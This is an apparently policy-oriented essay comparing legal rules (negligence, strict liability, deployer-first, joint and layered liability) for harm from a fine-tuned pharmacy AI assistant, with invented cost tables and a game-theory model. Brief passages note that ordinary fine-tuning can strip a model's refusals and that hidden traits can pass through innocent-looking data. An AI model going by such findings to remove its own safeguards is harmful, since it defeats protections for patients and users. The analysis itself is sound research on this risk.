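In 1972, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed proposed that when it is unclear who could prevent a harm most cheaply, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily pay others to prevent it. D could use its contracts to pay for better data or records, while A has no contact with most of the firms that download its weights. But a small clinic can't negotiate much, so even this test doesn't clearly show which firm should bear the cost.

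### Paying only for what a firm saw

A firm's ability to see a failure can mean what it did see (actual observability) or what it would have seen with reasonable effort (attainable observability). The difference matters a great deal once the firm's liability depends on that ability.

Suppose a firm's product causes expected harm of 100. Monitoring costs 10, reveals every failure and prevents half the harm. The table uses these invented figures to show the firm's total cost under four rules.

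| What the firm must pay for | If it monitors | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Only the failures it saw | 10 + 50 = 60 | 0 |
| Failures that reasonable monitoring would have shown | 10 + 50 = 60 | 100 |
| All harm, careless or not (strict liability) | 10 + 50 = 60 | 100 |
| Only harm that its carelessness caused (negligence) | 10 | 50 |

Monitoring lowers the total cost to everyone from 100 to 60. A firm that pays only for failures it saw would still choose not to monitor, because monitoring costs it 60 while avoiding it costs nothing. The other three rules all make monitoring cheaper for the firm than not monitoring.

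A rule based on attainable observability gives the same result as strict liability here only because monitoring reveals every failure. If some failures were beyond any reasonable monitoring, strict liability would make the firm pay for those too. Under negligence, a firm that monitors has met its duty, so the patients bear the remaining 50.

Companies have missed failures they had the means to see. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes what seems to be the same attack as lasting four and a half days, with about 17,600 recovered actions. If OpenAI had been liable only for what its staff noticed, it would have owed nothing for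 the period before they realised.

Even strict liability can discourage monitoring when injured people rarely discover the cause. Suppose that without monitoring, patients would recover only half their losses because many never connect their illness with the assistant. Monitoring would create records that lead to full payment. It still costs the firm 60, but not monitoring now costs 50. With these figures, monitoring saves the firm money only if patients would otherwise recover more than 60 per cent of their losses.

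*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) makes a broader argument of this kind. It argues that society depends heavily on the leading developers to discover the risks of their own models, and that liability after the event is "actively perverse" in some respects. It proposes regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts who have the power to investigate. A more modest remedy would be for courts to treat missing records as evidence against a firm that should have kept them. In the example, the cost of not looking would then rise back towards 100.

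### How much monitoring is reasonable?

Under negligence law, courts have to decide what a firm should have seen. An article in Lawfare explains that they consult precedent and expert opinion, and that breaking a safety statute or an industry standard counts heavily against a defendant. This works well in industries with established practices, which AI doesn't yet have. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that negligence is harder for claimants to prove while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. But he also thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

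If hardly any firm monitors its model, common practice is a poor guide to what counts as reasonable care. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an American appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but the court held the owners liable because radios were cheap and the danger was serious. A court could reason the same way about a clinic that never checked its AI assistant's answers.

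What D could reasonably have seen also depends on how often the assistant fails. If it gets a fifth of children's doses wrong, a pharmacist who reads ten such answers has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, the pharmacist would have to read about 3,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance. It seems fair to expect D to catch the frequent error, but to catch the rare one D would need either a large budget or automated checks it can trust.

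Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without access to the underlying data. A grossly excessive drug dose might support the same inference, but a slightly excessive one probably wouldn't, because whether it is excessive depends on the patient's weight and other medicines.

Privacy limits what a host can reasonably watch. C handles every conversation, but making it liable for every failure it could have found by reading them would encourage it to read everything. If C were excused whenever it had promised to keep nothing, it could offer zero retention partly to avoid liability. The duty to check conversations could pass to whoever asks for the deletion. If D wants C to keep no text, D would have to keep a copy and check samples itself. C could still record the model version and settings,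 which contain nothing about the patient.

### Open weights

Once A has published its weights, it can't watch what others do with them. If A's liability depended on what it could see during use, publishing the weights would remove nearly all of that liability, while a competitor that offered the same model through an API would remain liable. A firm could then escape responsibility by giving up its ability to see how its model is used.

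Two legal scholars reject special treatment for openness on other grounds. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces this treatment to a discredited theory that charities should be immune from lawsuits, and argues that giving something away doesn't entitle the giver to cause harm. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open models to the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research.

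A could still see a good deal before publication. It could fine-tune its own model on 100 ordinary examples and check whether the model still refused harmful requests, as Guo and colleagues did. A rule based on what each party could have observed could hold A responsible for what such tests would have shown, and B and D for what they could see afterwards. This seems better than full immunity or liability for every use.

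Publishing also lets B and C examine the model more closely than an API customer can. A rule that made A liable for every download might discourage publication and leave D with models that only their developers could examine. No one knows how much harm publication prevents by letting others examine the model.

### Strict liability for base developers

Supporters of strict liability often compare AI development with keeping a tiger or using dynamite. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already makes people pay for harm caused by "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful.

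Negligence law seldom questions whether someone should have engaged in an activity in the first place. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a car crash, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the benefits of driving an SUV instead of a lighter car justified the extra danger to others. In an AI case, a court would probably ask whether the developer had used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a system.

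In the monitoring example, suppose the product earns the firm 40 before these costs. With monitoring, the product costs society 60, so it does more harm than good if its value to others is no greater than those earnings. The firm goes ahead under negligence because it pays only 10, but stays out of the business under strict liability because it would pay 60.

This argument is strongest for rare, catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would apply strict liability only to catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Law professor Deven Desai argues in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) that existing law might already cover software that escapes from a sealed test environment. Desai cites an 1868 English ruling that anyone who keeps something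 likely to cause harm if it escapes is liable for the damage.

Existing American law also doesn't treat an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is in common use. That would exclude the clinic's chatbot, and the model bill would exclude a single wrong dose. Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider the technology socially useful. A legislature would have to pass a much broader rule to help this patient.

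Making liability follow the ability to see failures would have some advantages. A large developer could spread the cost of injuries across all its paying customers. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers now use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. Both fears are plausible. A developer that gives away its weights can't raise its price to cover the expected cost of injuries. If 10,000 firms download a model and each causes an expected €100 of harm a year, the developer would owe an expected €1 million a year while earning nothing directly from those firms.

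A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to supervise them closely or run the pharmacy assistant itself. One company would then have all the logs, which would help an investigation, but the clinic would have fewer suppliers to choose from. Exempting open models would reduce that problem, but it would also give developers an incentive to publish models they don't want to answer for.

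### Making the deployer pay first

Under a deployer-first rule, the patient collects from D, and D recovers money from B or A if it can show they contributed. The patient knows who D is, and D decided to use the assistant for questions about medicines. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that the generality and adaptability of general-purpose AI make it a poor target for regulation, which supports placing duties closer to where the AI is used.

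*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that under this rule companies also couldn't avoid liability by choosing an open-weight model, because whoever deploys the model remains liable. The proposal extends to criminal liability, which would be hard to justify for a clinic that had tested its assistant properly.

The main objection is that recourse may fail. D's contract may cap what it can recover, as in the earlier example, where the cap was €24,000 against a €500,000 payment. D may also be unable to pay the patient. Kahn's newsletter reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, the company behind the app in the *Garcia* case, had filed for bankruptcy.

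Compulsory insurance could compensate patients when a deployer is bankrupt, if insurers will sell it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that strict liability for deployers would discourage the use of AI agents if firms had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They have an interest in the problem, since their paper proposes legal infrastructure for this purpose. But the concern is reasonable, because an insurer can't easily price the clinic's risk without test results from B and some record of past failures.

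### How one firm's duty changes another's effort

A duty on D may also affect how much A invests in safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this using game theory, the mathematics of how parties respond to one another's choices. In the simplest version, a base developer brings a model to safety level s₀, and a downstream firm then raises it to s₁. Their profits are

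developer's profit = δrs₁ − c₀s₀²

downstream firm's profit = (1 − δ)rs₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)².

The product earns r for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share δ of this revenue. The constants c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work, which rises faster and faster as a firm does more of it. The firms agree on δ before they invest. Either can then walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

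A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either firm. The table uses Laufer and colleagues' formulas with r, c₀ and c₁ set to 1 and revenue split equally.

| Floors | Developer's contribution | Downstream firm's addition | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
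| Downstream firm must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and downstream firm 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With a floor of 0.49 on the downstream firm alone, the developer stops investing because it knows that firm must reach 0.49 anyway. The final product is slightly less safe than it would be without any rule. The loss would be larger with a floor just above 0.375, which by the same formulas would reduce safety by a quarter, from 0.5 to about 0.375. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, as long as both firms receive part of the revenue, there is always some weak floor on the downstream firm that backfires.

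A strict floor on the downstream firm improves safety, but the developer takes all the profit. With suitable floors on both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than without rules. Each firm wanted the other to invest more from the start, but the downstream firm couldn't credibly promise to do so until the floors made that promise enforceable.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the weak rule to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties. The suppliers may then relax their own checks. The rule is weak if the safety floor it sets is no higher than the level the firms would have reached without it. Laufer also says the model doesn't determine whether policymakers should choose liability, audits or taxes.

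That warning matters because a firm that has met its floor owes nothing more, whereas a deployer liable for every injury still gains by making its product safer. It would also pay more for a safer base model, which might encourage A to improve.

That price signal works only if D can tell which base model is safer. In the game, each firm knows the other's costs and the downstream firm sees how safe the developer's model is, but D may have only a model card. The game also assumes that the downstream firm never lowers safety, although Guo and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning could remove most of a model's refusals. It includes no injured outsiders, only revenue that rises with safety. The result is a good reason to worry about putting duties on D alone, but it doesn't establish that deployer-first liability would make products less safe, especially if D can in practice recover money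 from A and B.

### Joint liability until a firm proves its share

Another rule would let the patient collect full damages from any firm that contributed, and make each firm prove that its share was smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) proposes joint and several liability across the chain and counts the developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers. Also placing the burden of proof on the firms would give each of them a reason to keep records. C, for instance, could use its signed version log to show that it had served the right model.

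This protects the patient well, because if B is bankrupt the other firms cover its share. But it can be very unfair to whichever firm still has money. If D went bankrupt, C might have to pay for D's careless prompt, unless C could escape liability by proving that it contributed nothing.

B and D would have a harder time proving their shares. In the invented test, each of their changes was necessary for most of the failures, and it would take thousands of runs to tell their Shapley shares apart. No record can establish a uniquely correct way to divide the effect of an interaction, so the law would need a default for that part, such as an equal split.

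An equal split can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. The firm in the earlier example can spend 10 to prevent harm of 50. If four firms share all losses equally, the firm saves 12.5 by taking the precaution, so it still has reason to do so. If six firms share them, it saves only about 8.3 and would prefer to do nothing, although the precaution is worth five times its cost. A firm that neglected an obvious check should therefore pay more than an equal share, so the court must still decide what that firm could have seen.

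### Liability by layer and a rule for fine-tuners

Control and observability often belong to different firms. C can see every conversation but controls few of the causes of a wrong dose, while A shaped the model but can't see how it is used. Rules based on control would therefore assign more liability to A and less to C than rules based on observability.

Hilbert divides a machine-learning system into layers, from the choice of training objective, through training and deployment, to the user's request and supervision after release. Hilbert would trace the deliberate choices people make at each layer and grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the result was. D would be responsible for asking the assistant to be brief, and B for choosing conversations that were nearly all about adults.

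This fits ordinary ideas of fairness, since nobody pays for someone else's decision. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would consider each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but keep the regulated organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. The App Association, which lobbies for small software companies, also wants responsibility to depend on knowledge and the capacity to reduce risk. Organisations with different interests can support this principle partly because it doesn't specify anyone's share of the liability.

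Hilbert acknowledges four remaining gaps: who owes what when many parties build one system, how to prove fault inside an opaque model, harms that appear only after release, and remedies too slow for the technology. The first two are the patient's main problems. Separate liability for each layer would work well once an investigation had found the cause, but if the investigation failed, every firm could blame another layer. Separate liability therefore needs to be combined with a rule about who pays while the cause is unknown.

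Leyi Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, proposes a separate rule for fine-tuners. Zhang argues that fine-tuning changes what a model can do and how it behaves, so the law is wrong to treat it as ordinary use. Liability would be based on the fine-tuner's control over those changes. The fine-tuner would owe a duty of care throughout the process, be separately responsible for its data, and have to disclose risks and keep records.

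Zhang would judge new capabilities by an objective standard of foreseeability, based on what a competent fine-tuner should have expected rather than what B did expect. B couldn't then excuse a loss of refusals by saying it had never heard of the problem. If a hidden trait passed through innocent-looking data, B would have had a good excuse before researchers described subliminal learning in 2025, but would have a weaker one now.

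Williams, Schuett and Anderljung support the case for duties on firms that modify a model, because these firms can remove its safety features and make rules for the original developer ineffective. The experiments on fine-tuning are consistent with this. But the scope of a rule for fine-tuners is hard to define, because changes in a model's behaviour don't correspond neatly to changes in its weights. A firm could avoid the rule by putting its pharmacy instructions in a very long prompt, even if the prompt caused just as many wrong doses. Firms that fine-tune through a developer's own service also lack the weights, so they should have to run only the tests that the service permits.

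### Where the disagreement lies

Supporters of these rules disagree about facts less often than they seem to. A deployer-first rule determines whom the patient can collect from, and liability by layer determines how the firms split the damages. A country could adopt both and add Zhang's record-keeping duties for fine-tuners.

There is a real conflict over who should bear the harm that careful firms can't prevent, the remaining 50 in the monitoring example. Negligence leaves it with patients, while strict liability moves it to firms and their customers. The choice is partly a question of fairness, which no experiment can answer, but evidence could show how many useful products firms would withdraw under strict liability. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on the site Hyperdimensional, makes the fairly extreme prediction that liability could bring the growth of American software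 "to a dramatic halt". Insurance prices would be a better guide. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect the availability of insurance to influence how much liability it is reasonable to impose.

People also disagree about who can prevent failures most easily. The fine-tuning experiments support a duty on B to retest its model and a duty on A to warn that safety results may not survive fine-tuning. The studies of prompts support a duty on D to test the finished assistant. Together they are evidence against making A solely responsible for ordinary injuries, but they have little bearing on catastrophic harm from a developer's own tests, where there may be no deployer.

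The choice between holding D liable first and making every firm jointly liable depends largely on whether the cost can later be passed up the chain. Standard-form contracts, liability caps and deployer bankruptcies suggest that it often can't. The claim that upstream firms take less care when others carry the duty rests mainly on Laufer and colleagues' model, which doesn't measure any company's actual behavior.

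Attainable observability seems most useful for dividing the cost among the firms. If the patient's compensation depended on it, a family might have to argue for years about how many conversations a pharmacist should have read. It would be fairer for D and any other liable firm to pay the patient first and divide the bill afterward. A firm that skipped a cheap test or failed to keep a record it could lawfully have kept should then pay more of the part of the loss that nobody can explain.
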